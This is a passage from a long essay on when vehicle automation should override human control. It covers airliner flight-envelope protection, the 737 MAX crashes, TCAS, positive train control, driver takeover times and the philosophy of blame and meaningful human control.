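Aircraft designers have been choosing such thresholds since the 1980s. When the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, its computers relayed the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces and could reduce or reject them. Airline pilots have a better claim than most people to the final say over a machine. Unlike drivers, they train for years, rehearse emergencies in simulators and usually fly in pairs, and public investigators reconstruct their fatal crashes second by second.

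### The same command in an Airbus and a Boeing

Suppose an airliner comes out of cloud with a mountain ahead, and the pilot pulls back on the controls as hard as possible. Pulling too hard can cause a stall, in which the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes so steep that the wing loses lift. It can also overload the structure, a load engineers measure in g, where 1 g is the aircraft's normal weight. Airliners typically have a design limit of 2.5 g and a 50% safety factor, so the structure should hold up to about 3.75 g.

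An Airbus pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back can't stall the aircraft or exceed 2.5 g, because the control system imposes hard limits. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, explain that the stick normally commands a change in the flight path, but close to a stall it commands an angle of attack. Full deflection then gives the largest angle the system permits, which is generally smaller than the one at which the wing produces the most lift. A separate limit caps the load. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999), the aircraft also retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust.

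Boeing's limits are soft, meaning that pilots can override them. In a Boeing 777, the control column gets heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall. Pilots can usually "trim" an aircraft so that it holds a speed without any force on the column, but the 777 doesn't allow this below a minimum speed, so the pilot has to keep pulling to fly slower. Warnings also sound, but a pilot who keeps pulling can still exceed 2.5 g or stall the aircraft. A guarded switch gives the pilot direct control of the aircraft.

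John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, defended the hard limits in Aviation Today. Ordinary airline pilots may rarely exceed 1.25 g in their whole career, so few of them know what 2.5 g feels like. With a hard limit, they can pull the stick fully back at once without worrying about a stall, and the aircraft loses less height than if they approached the limit gradually. According to the article, 100 feet (30 metres) is the difference between survival and death in most crashes into terrain.

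Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for the American pilots' union, replied that hitting a mountain damages an aircraft more than overloading it does. He wanted a button on the sidestick that would allow an extra half g with each press. Lauber objected that this could turn the beginning of a stall into a full stall, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use the button.

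Both men discussed a China Airlines 747 that fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 over the Pacific in 1985. The recovery put 5 g on the plane and tore off large parts of the tail, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco. Rogers's side thought the crew had saved themselves by exceeding the permitted load. Lauber said that an Airbus would have descended to keep its speed, and so would never have fallen out of control. He may well be right, but his answer assumes that the designers foresaw the situation, and he conceded that there were probably situations they hadn't foreseen.

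Accident data support having limits but do not show which kind is better. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport flights between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved an aircraft with computerised (fly-by-wire) controls, but those aircraft include the 777, which has soft limits. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) credits the latest generations of protected airliners with 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and it doesn't separate the effect of the limits from that of other improvements in newer aircraft. Airbus also counts the 777 among the protected types, so the figure doesn't compare the two kinds of limit.

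### Landing on the Hudson

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost nearly all its thrust. The captain glided the plane to the Hudson River. To touch down gently, a pilot has to raise the nose just before landing, a maneuver called the flare.

The US NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), found that the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below its lowest recommended speed during the last 200 feet. Below 150 feet, its sensors measured an angle of attack high enough to activate the stall protection. The captain pulled the sidestick fully back in the last 50 feet, but the computers damped his command, and he had no button to request the full angle of attack. The aircraft hit the water at 13 to 14 degrees, although the maximum for its weight and configuration was 17.5.

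The hard touchdown broke open the rear fuselage and water came in. All 155 people survived, five of them with serious injuries. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, states in *Airbus SAS A320-214* that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB also found that the protection let the captain pull fully back with no risk of stalling. Without it, a pilot that busy, at that speed, might have stalled a few metres above the water, so the inhibited flare is a weaker argument for Rogers's button than it first seems. The investigators attributed the difficult flare partly to the low speed. They asked the regulator to have pilots taught about the damping, but did not ask Airbus to remove it.

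The cockpit warnings may have mattered more. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but alerts about approaching ground take priority over it. Fifteen of those alerts sounded in the last 300 feet, although the captain was deliberately descending to the water, and he never heard the low-speed warning. If he had kept more speed, the stall protection would not have activated. The ditching checklist includes a step to switch off the ground alerts, but the crew were using the checklist for a double engine failure, which lacked that step, and they would not have had time to reach it anyway.

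### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing is known for giving pilots final authority, so it is surprising that its worst recent failure involved an automated system. The company added this system, MCAS, to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack. When a sensor on the nose indicated too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

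Pilots could counteract MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. Pulling the column back, which interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop it. The crew could stop it with two cut-out switches that disconnected all electric trim, if they realised that the stabiliser was the problem.

Before the first crash, mechanics in Bali had fitted a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test didn't detect the error. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew used the cut-out switches. They landed in Jakarta and reported some of the faults, but didn't mention that they had used the switches. The following morning, 29 October 2018, the aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610 with a different crew. They faced a shaking control column, conflicting speed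 and altitude readings, and frequent radio calls. They counteracted MCAS more than twenty times without identifying the cause, and all 189 people aboard died when the aircraft crashed into the sea.

Indonesian investigators judged the system's design and certification inadequate. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that they listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor.

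Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its sensor failed just after take-off. This crew did use the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' finding that the probable cause was MCAS acting repeatedly on the false reading.

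Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* calls it highly unusual that American and French investigators published separate comments. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and noted that Boeing had informed airlines about MCAS four months before the crash. Neither point justifies relying on a single sensor, since birds regularly hit aircraft.

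Crews on all three flights could switch MCAS off, but only one did so in time to keep control. An off switch gives little protection if the person must first diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and never pushes harder than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column.

Comparing sensors helps, but several can be wrong at the same time. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe an A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008 while its crew were checking the stall protection. Two of its three sensors had frozen in place. The computers rejected the third, which was working, because it disagreed with the other two, and the protection never activated. A year later, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The stall protection switched off for lack of data,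 as its designers intended, and the copilot held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. When sensor failures disable hard limits, pilots lose that protection just when their information is least reliable.

### Contradictory instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. If TCAS is not flying either aircraft, it can only advise the crews.

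On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while technicians had some of his equipment out of service. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instruction, repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

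German investigators found that the controller had reacted too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed international and company documents that were incomplete and partly contradictory on whether a crew should follow the controller or TCAS.

The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction would have taken the Tupolev below a level Boeing, while TCAS would have taken it above a descending one. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. There are still good reasons to prefer TCAS in the last minute, since it updates faster than a controller's radar and coordinates both aircraft. International rules now require pilots to follow it even when a controller says otherwise,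 unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

### A pilot who intended to crash

In the cases so far, the pilots wanted a safe flight and the automation was designed to support one. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the copilot alone in the cockpit, and the copilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The A320 descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

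The aircraft's hard limits didn't block the descent, because its speed, bank and angle of attack all stayed within the permitted range and every flight includes a descent towards a low altitude. Ground warnings sounded near the end, but on this aircraft they don't trigger any manoeuvre. Air traffic controllers called and got no reply. The captain tried to break down the cockpit door. Airlines had reinforced these doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the person inside could refuse entry even to someone with the emergency code.

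French investigators concluded that the copilot had planned the crash, and that medical checks had failed to keep him from flying. He had hidden his illness, partly because he feared losing his licence and income. The investigators recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality and better support for pilots who become unfit to fly. They didn't recommend redesigning the cockpit door, because the lock has to keep out hijackers, even though a pilot can also use it to shut out the captain.

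An automatic pull-up that no pilot could cancel might have saved this flight. But it would also act on faulty data, as MCAS did, and a pilot gliding down to land on a river would need a way to stop it. Letting someone on the ground take over would give that person, or anyone who stole their access, the same power the copilot had.

### Recovery at the last moment

American F-16 fighters have had an automatic pull-up that the pilot can cancel since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and continually calculates whether an escape manoeuvre would still clear the ground. When almost no margin remains, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

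The system is designed to act this late because fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted them. By the time it acts, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the pilot very likely needs help. In terms of the previous section's rule for intervening, the danger is then close to certain and the pilot's chance of avoiding it is close to zero.

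Defence Blog notes that the system needs no action from the pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious, and that the pilot can override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and survived because the aircraft rolled upright by itself. The latest count from AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, is 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, but it dates from around 2020, so the total may now be higher. The count has no comparison group, though one is hardly necessary when an unconscious pilot is diving towards the ground.

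The override adds little risk when the pilot is unconscious, since they won't use it. The risk could be greater with a disoriented pilot who is sure that the aircraft is the right way up and cancels the manoeuvre that would save them.

### An aircraft that lands itself

The electronics company Garmin makes an emergency autoland system that takes full control of a light aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot seems incapacitated. It then picks an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands, and stops the aircraft on the runway, unless a pilot disengages it.

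Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. People can pass out within minutes at that height. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) reports that the system engaged when the cabin pressure fell below a safe level. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) adds that the aircraft had lost contact with air traffic control and carried two pilots and no passengers.

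Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They could have taken back control but, after what FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* describes as initial confusion, they let the system land the aircraft near Denver, citing cloud, mountains and ice. Autoland is meant for pilots who can't fly, so in one sense it started needlessly, but this did no harm because the pilots could cancel it and had good reasons not to. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes the operator praising their judgement.

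One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, though regulators have continued to approve the system for more aircraft types. In February 2026, the HondaJet Elite II became the first twin-engine jet to receive it.

### Trains that stop against the driver's command

Positive train control, which American law requires on many main lines, gives the driver much less say. In the most widely used design, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position by satellite and receives the speed limits, signals and switch positions ahead by radio. It uses the train's speed, weight and length and the slope of the track to work out where braking must begin. It warns the driver first, and if the driver doesn't slow down enough, it applies the brakes. The driver can't release them until the train has stopped. Crews can turn off the equipment when it breaks down, but they need permission and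 must then follow stricter operating rules.

Congress passed the mandate in 2008, weeks after a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train head-on. The driver had been texting, and twenty-five people died. Lawmakers also had in mind a 2005 accident in Graniteville, South Carolina, where a crew had left a switch in the wrong position. A freight train carrying chlorine ran into a parked train, and nine people died, most of them from the chlorine.

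Railways had until 2015 to install positive train control, and Congress later extended the deadline to 2018, with some railways allowed until the end of 2020. In 2015, a train entered a bend in Philadelphia at 106 mph (171 km/h), where the limit was 50 mph, and eight people died. In 2017, a train near DuPont, Washington, entered a 30 mph bend at nearly 80 mph, and three people died. The system was not yet operating on either stretch, and it would have slowed both trains.

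The system's overall effect is difficult to measure because the accidents it is meant to prevent were already rare. The NTSB has counted about 150 since 1969 that it could have prevented, with some 300 deaths, or roughly six a year. A low count over a few years could therefore be chance. Railways report how often the system brakes a train, but some of those drivers would have braked in time themselves. In 2010 the government forecast that installation would cost about twenty times as much as the accidents it would prevent. The system also does not stop trains from hitting people who walk onto the tracks or cars that stop on level crossings, and these collisions cause most of the deaths on American railways.

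### Drivers without a pilot's training

Pilots often misunderstand their automation despite their training. An FAA expert team (1996) heard about "automation surprises" at every meeting it held with airlines and pilots' organisations. Crews asked why the aircraft had done something and what it would do next. Some switched the autopilot on in emergencies that called for manual flying, as an Airbus crew did before crashing at Nagoya in 1994. Many wrongly believed that an autopilot would never take an aircraft outside its normal limits.

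Drivers don't train in simulators, and they borrow and rent cars they have never driven. Their override therefore has to be a movement they already know, such as flooring the accelerator, and has to work without their first working out what went wrong. A cut-out switch like the one on the 737 MAX would be nearly useless to a driver with one second to react.

Lack of skill is also an argument for hard limits, and here Lauber's reasoning applies more strongly to drivers than to pilots. He compared Airbus's limits to anti-skid brakes, which release and reapply faster than a person can. Rogers answered that pilots can switch their anti-skid brakes off. Most drivers can't, and they don't mind, because anti-skid brakes, unlike a speed limiter, help them do what they are trying to do.

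Cars can have almost the same sensor failures as aircraft. A car that brakes or limits its speed based on one camera has the same weakness as MCAS, and a garage that replaces a windscreen can misalign the camera behind it, much as mechanics miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor. A limiter that requires its camera and map to agree could still fail as the computers did at Perpignan, for example if roadworks have ended but the temporary sign and the map entry both remain.

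Stopping, the railway's response to danger, works less well for cars, because signalling keeps the track behind a stopped train clear, while a car that stops in the fast lane may have a lorry behind it. The F-16's rule of intervening only at the last moment suits emergency braking better, but a fighter is avoiding ground that doesn't move and usually has empty sky to climb into. Emergency braking in a car depends on predicting what pedestrians and other drivers will do, so even a late intervention will sometimes be wrong.

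TCAS works because both aircraft carry it and both crews follow the same rule. Roads will have cyclists, pedestrians and old cars for decades, so a car can't rely on coordinated escape manoeuvres. But it still needs a settled order of priority for conflicting instructions, for instance when a police officer waves it through a red light.

Airlines also screen their pilots, though the Germanwings crash shows that screening can fail. States screen drivers far less, and many more drivers than pilots are drunk, ill or angry. But dangerous driving is often easier for a machine to detect than the copilot's descent was. A car doing 100 km/h through a town centre is dangerous whatever its driver intends, so a limiter can slow it to 50 km/h without any information about intent.

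## Responsibility when control is shared

Drivers who dislike cars that can overrule them often point out that they will have to answer for any crash. If the police are going to charge the driver, surely the driver should have the last word over the brakes. Behind this complaint is a popular principle, that whoever bears responsibility should hold control. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

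1. It is fair to blame people only for what they control.
2. When a car crashes, we blame its driver.
3. Drivers control a car that can act by itself only if they can override it.

So it is fair to blame drivers only if they can override the machine. All three premises are roughly true of an ordinary car, but automation makes each one harder to defend.

### Blame without an override

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people can be blamed for an action only if they had "guidance control" over it. People have this control if the process that produced the action was their own and would have responded to strong reasons against the action. An agoraphobic who can't leave the house to help an injured neighbour lacks guidance control, because fear stops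 them from acting on a reason they accept. A brainwashed person also lacks it, because they act on somebody else's reasons.

Guidance control doesn't require the power to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a learner in a car with dual controls who turns right because she wants to. The instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried anything else, but did not need to. She is responsible for the turn although she could not have prevented it. Similarly, a driver who hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h while looking at a phone deserves blame whether or not the car would have let them drive at 60.

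Responsibility for a crash can also rest on control someone had earlier. A very drunk driver may be unable to respond at the moment of impact, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver, we would trace it to that person instead. By the same reasoning, someone who switches on an automated mode in weather that the manual rules out may be to blame for the crash, even if the car gives them no way to take over.

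Criminal offences usually require knowledge, intention and opportunity, but under strict liability a person may have to pay for harm they merely caused. The premise that blame requires control therefore holds for moral blame and most crimes, but not for compensation, and the control need not be the ability to override the system.

### Moving responsibility instead of control

Legislators can change the practice of blaming the driver. British and German rules already shift some liability away from the person in the driver's seat, and a fleet operator that can stop its vehicles remotely is an obvious party to hold responsible for them. If the law no longer blames the driver, fairness doesn't require giving the driver an override.

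The principle that responsibility and control belong together does not settle who should have them, and it can even be used against drivers. A manufacturer that has to pay for every crash in automated mode could argue that it should hold the control because it bears the responsibility, and refuse to let an owner take the wheel at 120 km/h. Drivers who want the final say need a different argument, such as the importance of acting on their own values.

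Moving responsibility to a company does not by itself prevent crashes. A parliament can make the company liable, which gives victims someone to sue, but somebody in the company also has to know what the car can't do and be in a position to act on it.

### Tracking and tracing

This problem first drew wide attention in the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" because a person can take part in an attack and still have little control over it, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions that any system must meet to be under meaningful human control, and apply them to cars as well as weapons.

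One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts on which those reasons depend, in a wide enough range of situations. They illustrate this with software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no mistakes, but someone then found that it was relying on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A car that recognised pedestrians only at marked crossings would have the same defect, even if it had a good record on roads where everyone used the crossings.

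Under the other condition, tracing, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The reasons that a system tracks may be those of designers or legislators rather than its user, so a car can be under meaningful human control while it refuses its driver's command. Meeting the two conditions also does not ensure that a system is used well. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon on an unlawful attack is guilty because the commander has meaningful control over it.

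### A car with two modes

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) apply these conditions to cars that a person can either drive or supervise. They discuss a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and the driver died. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had performed within its limits and the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

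Tracing can easily fail in such a car. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but passes responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts it but overestimates the car, perhaps because of a name like "Autopilot", or overestimates their own ability to step in. Neither then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

The car met the tracking condition only in part. It responded to the driver's immediate intentions, and would have slowed down if he had braked in time. But it served his more general aim of arriving safely badly. It didn't detect the lorry. It also didn't detect that he was in no position to intervene, so it never slowed down and pulled over when he failed to respond to the warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control, and that better automation can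 increase it.

They sketch a simple rule by which such cars would act on the most immediate reason that doesn't conflict with a more general one. In their first story, Lucy is driving manually through fog when her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. She wants to go straight ahead, but she wants even more to get home safely. Her neighbour John then reaches the wreck with his car in automated mode. He knows he ought to help, but he is tired and presses the accelerator. His car disables the pedals and the steering wheel, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and get out.

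John has lost control of his car in every ordinary sense, yet the car could count as being under meaningful human control because it tracks the legal duty to rescue. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes reasons that motivate a person from reasons that would justify an action. Here, John's wish to go home motivates him, while the victims' need for help would justify an action. A system can track either kind of reason.

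Meaningful human control therefore can't settle a dispute between a driver and the state, because someone must first decide whose reasons are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this, and they don't recommend John's car. Their rule would also favour general reasons too consistently. For example, a family fleeing a wildfire would presumably have to obey the speed limit, because the traffic law is more general than their plan to escape.

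### Overtaking a cyclist

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews with 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, to examine what tracking would require on an ordinary trip. The specialists gave reasons that a vehicle should take into account, which the researchers sorted into 13 kinds, including safety, the law, fairness, comfort, efficiency, emissions and local customs.

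The specialists then watched a video in which an automated vehicle takes a passenger to an important meeting. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids crossing into it, and there is no safe passing zone in sight.

Many in the group expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist because its makers would have programmed it to obey the law. Only one, the group's sole legal specialist, thought it *should* stay there. Several others thought it should overtake, because a car that follows closely can unnerve the cyclist, frustrate the passenger and disrupt the traffic behind. They disagreed about whether overtaking was more dangerous than the disruption caused by staying behind.

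Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's simple rule, the vehicle would stay put, because the law is a more general reason than the passenger's wish to be punctual. Suryana and colleagues draw more flexible guidelines from their interviews. Safety always comes first, and obeying the law is the default, with tightly limited exceptions. If strict obedience would defeat legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the vehicle may do the practical thing, provided that this is fully safe.

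These guidelines are reasonable, but the example shows how much depends on the word "safe". Road authorities often paint double lines where drivers can't see far enough ahead to overtake, so a lane that looks empty may not stay empty for long. A programmer would need to specify how much clear road is enough. The interviews also don't show how cyclists themselves would weigh these reasons, since the specialists were guessing on their behalf and mostly worked in the Netherlands, Britain or the United States.

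Five of the specialists expected the person in the car to take over and cross the line. The vehicle would then have obeyed the law, and the person would get the fine. This may be fair when someone calmly decides to overtake a bicycle, but most of the hard cases leave much less time to decide.

### Overrides that come too late

An override most plausibly gives drivers control when they are already driving. Someone who pushes past a speed limiter is watching the road, has a foot on the pedal and knows why they want to go faster. They are in a much better position to use an override than someone who has been supervising an automated car for half an hour.

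In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to take over from automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave operators the parts they can't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators are also supposed to monitor the machine, although people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Their skills fade from lack of practice, and when they have to take over, something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. The more reliable the automation, the less prepared they are. Even trained pilots can struggle to take over, as the 737 MAX crews did when they had switches to stop the automated system but little time to identify the fault.

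*Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, reviews experiments published up to about 2017 on how long drivers need to resume control. In emergencies, drivers of partly automated cars took between 1.2 and 15 seconds to respond. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 37 metres in 1.2 seconds and 460 metres in 15 seconds. When there was no emergency, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

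One experiment found that drivers who had eight seconds' warning did about as well as people driving manually, and another found that a safe takeover took seven seconds. But drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a takeover, and a car at motorway speed travels more than a kilometre in that time. Banks and colleagues also warn against designing for the average driver, because a warning that suits most people may come too late for the slowest. Better alerts may have shortened these times since then, but drivers still have to look up, work out what is happening and choose what to do.

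The Florida driver could override Autopilot at any time by braking or steering. According to Banks and colleagues, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip. He bears some responsibility for that, but a designer can predict that many people will stop paying attention to a car that rarely needs their help. A traffic psychologist in Suryana and colleagues' study advised against any design that depends on drivers staying alert.

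A driver who is already driving has a good claim to an override they can use, because they are held responsible for what the car does. This argument fails for a supervisor who gets two seconds' notice, because an override would not make it fair to blame them. The supervisor should instead be given more warning or held less responsible.

Supervisors have duties before the trip. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who use an automated system should check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this possible. For cars, this might mean new training and licences. Someone renting a car would find these duties hard to meet.

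### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. It compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in a passage quoted by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

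The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* applies the term "moral crumple zone" to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots whose speed sensors iced up over the Atlantic, and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Awad and Levine (2020) recount that the Uber car detected the need to brake a few seconds before the crash but didn't brake. The driver braked too late. A prosecutor cleared the company of criminal liability, while press reports focused on the driver's distraction. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

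The way people investigate crashes can encourage this. Banks and colleagues observe that investigators tend to examine each part of a system separately and blame human error if every part worked as specified. That leaves out how the parts worked together, what the company called the product and what its advertising led drivers to expect. They quote the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that human error should be the starting point of an explanation.

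People who are blamed for a crash are not always scapegoats. Uber's driver had the job of watching the road, and the Tesla driver ignored repeated warnings. Both had some control, though it was limited. A fair inquiry would examine what each driver understood about the car and whether they had a realistic chance to act.

### Missed and bad interventions

Awad and Levine ran five studies with participants in the United States to see how people distribute blame when a person and a machine share the driving. The participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. One party drives, while the other monitors and is supposed to step in if the driver makes a mistake. The person drives in some versions and the machine in others.

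In a missed intervention, the driving party heads for a pedestrian and the monitoring party fails to swerve, so both make a mistake. In a bad intervention, the driving party is on a safe course until the monitoring party swerves into the pedestrian, so only the monitoring party makes a mistake. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it was to blame and how much it had caused the death.

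The table shows the averages of these ratings in the first study, which recruited 786 participants online. The figures come from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research.

| Who is driving | What happens | Person's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Machine swerves into the pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Person swerves into the pedestrian | 87 | 16 |
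| Person | Neither avoids the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Neither avoids the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |

After a bad intervention, whoever swerved got most of the blame, and it made little difference whether that was the person or the machine. After a missed intervention, the person got more blame than the machine, whether the person was driving or monitoring. The machine also got less blame when it shared control with a person. In the second study, a car that drove alone and hit the pedestrian got a blame score of 76, but a machine that made the same mistake while sharing control scored 60 if it was driving and 49 if it was monitoring. This is close to what Elish describes.

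Participants also gave about 30 points to a person in a fully automated car who had no part in the driving. Perhaps they thought that anyone who gets into such a car accepts some responsibility. If so, people apply the principle that blame requires control less strictly than philosophers do.

The later studies support a more cautious conclusion. The third used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The fourth presented missed interventions as realistic newspaper articles to 375 people, and the fifth repeated this with 2,000 people representative of the American population. The person got more blame than the machine every time, but the gap shrank from about 17 points in the first two studies to 11 in the fourth and under three in the fifth. The last two studies also didn't include a car that drove alone, so they can't show whether Americans in general blame the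 machine less when a person is present.

Awad and Levine predict that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers after missed interventions, which would give companies too little reason to improve their cars. They therefore favour national safety rules over standards set by court cases. They point out that before the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars because people blamed the drivers. Companies did not design cars to protect people in a crash until legislation made them do so.

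A three-point gap is weak support for the prediction about juries. Jurors also hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, none of which happened in the studies. A jury that blames the driver more than the manufacturer can still order the manufacturer to pay a great deal. The case for national rules doesn't depend on juries being biased, since a court usually hears about a defect only after it has hurt someone.

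The contrast between missed and bad interventions could matter more to designers. When a person was driving, the machine's blame score was 53 for failing to prevent the crash and 84 for causing it. A company that wanted to avoid blame would make its cars intervene less often than safety requires, treating needless overrides as more harmful than they are. It would also have a reason to keep a person nominally in charge, since even a supervisor who can't realistically step in draws blame away from the car. Awad and Levine also worry that some drivers would learn not to correct a car's mistake so that the car would get the blame.

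Safety tests that fail a car for not braking make it harder for companies to hold back in this way. To discourage companies from shifting blame onto supervisors, a legislature could hold the manufacturer responsible for whatever the car does until the supervisor has had a realistic amount of time to take over.

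## Driverless vehicles and the proposal to ban human driving

If people make poor supervisors of automated cars, one solution is to build cars that need no supervisor. Sparrow and Howard (2017) favour this solution in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They argue that it is unethical to sell driverless vehicles as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should be illegal once the vehicles are safer for other people on the road. In their view, anyone who drove after that point would resemble a drunk robot, because they would endanger others when a safer driver was available.

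Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also conclude that the law should keep human drivers out of regular traffic once automated cars are significantly safer. The case for a ban has four premises:

1. Driverless vehicles are, or will become, safer than human drivers.
2. People who then drive themselves expose others to a risk that they could avoid.
3. The state may prohibit people from imposing avoidable risks on others if the cost of the prohibition is proportionate.
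4. Losing the wheel is a small cost compared with the deaths and injuries that a ban would prevent.

Sparrow and Howard's argument for a ban rests on harm to others, like the case for speed limiters. It isn't paternalistic, because they accept that people may have a right to risk their own lives. But a limiter still allows nearly every lawful use of a car, while a ban would also stop careful, law-abiding drivers.

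### Safer than which driver?

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

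| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. When Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, the one most clearly the company's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

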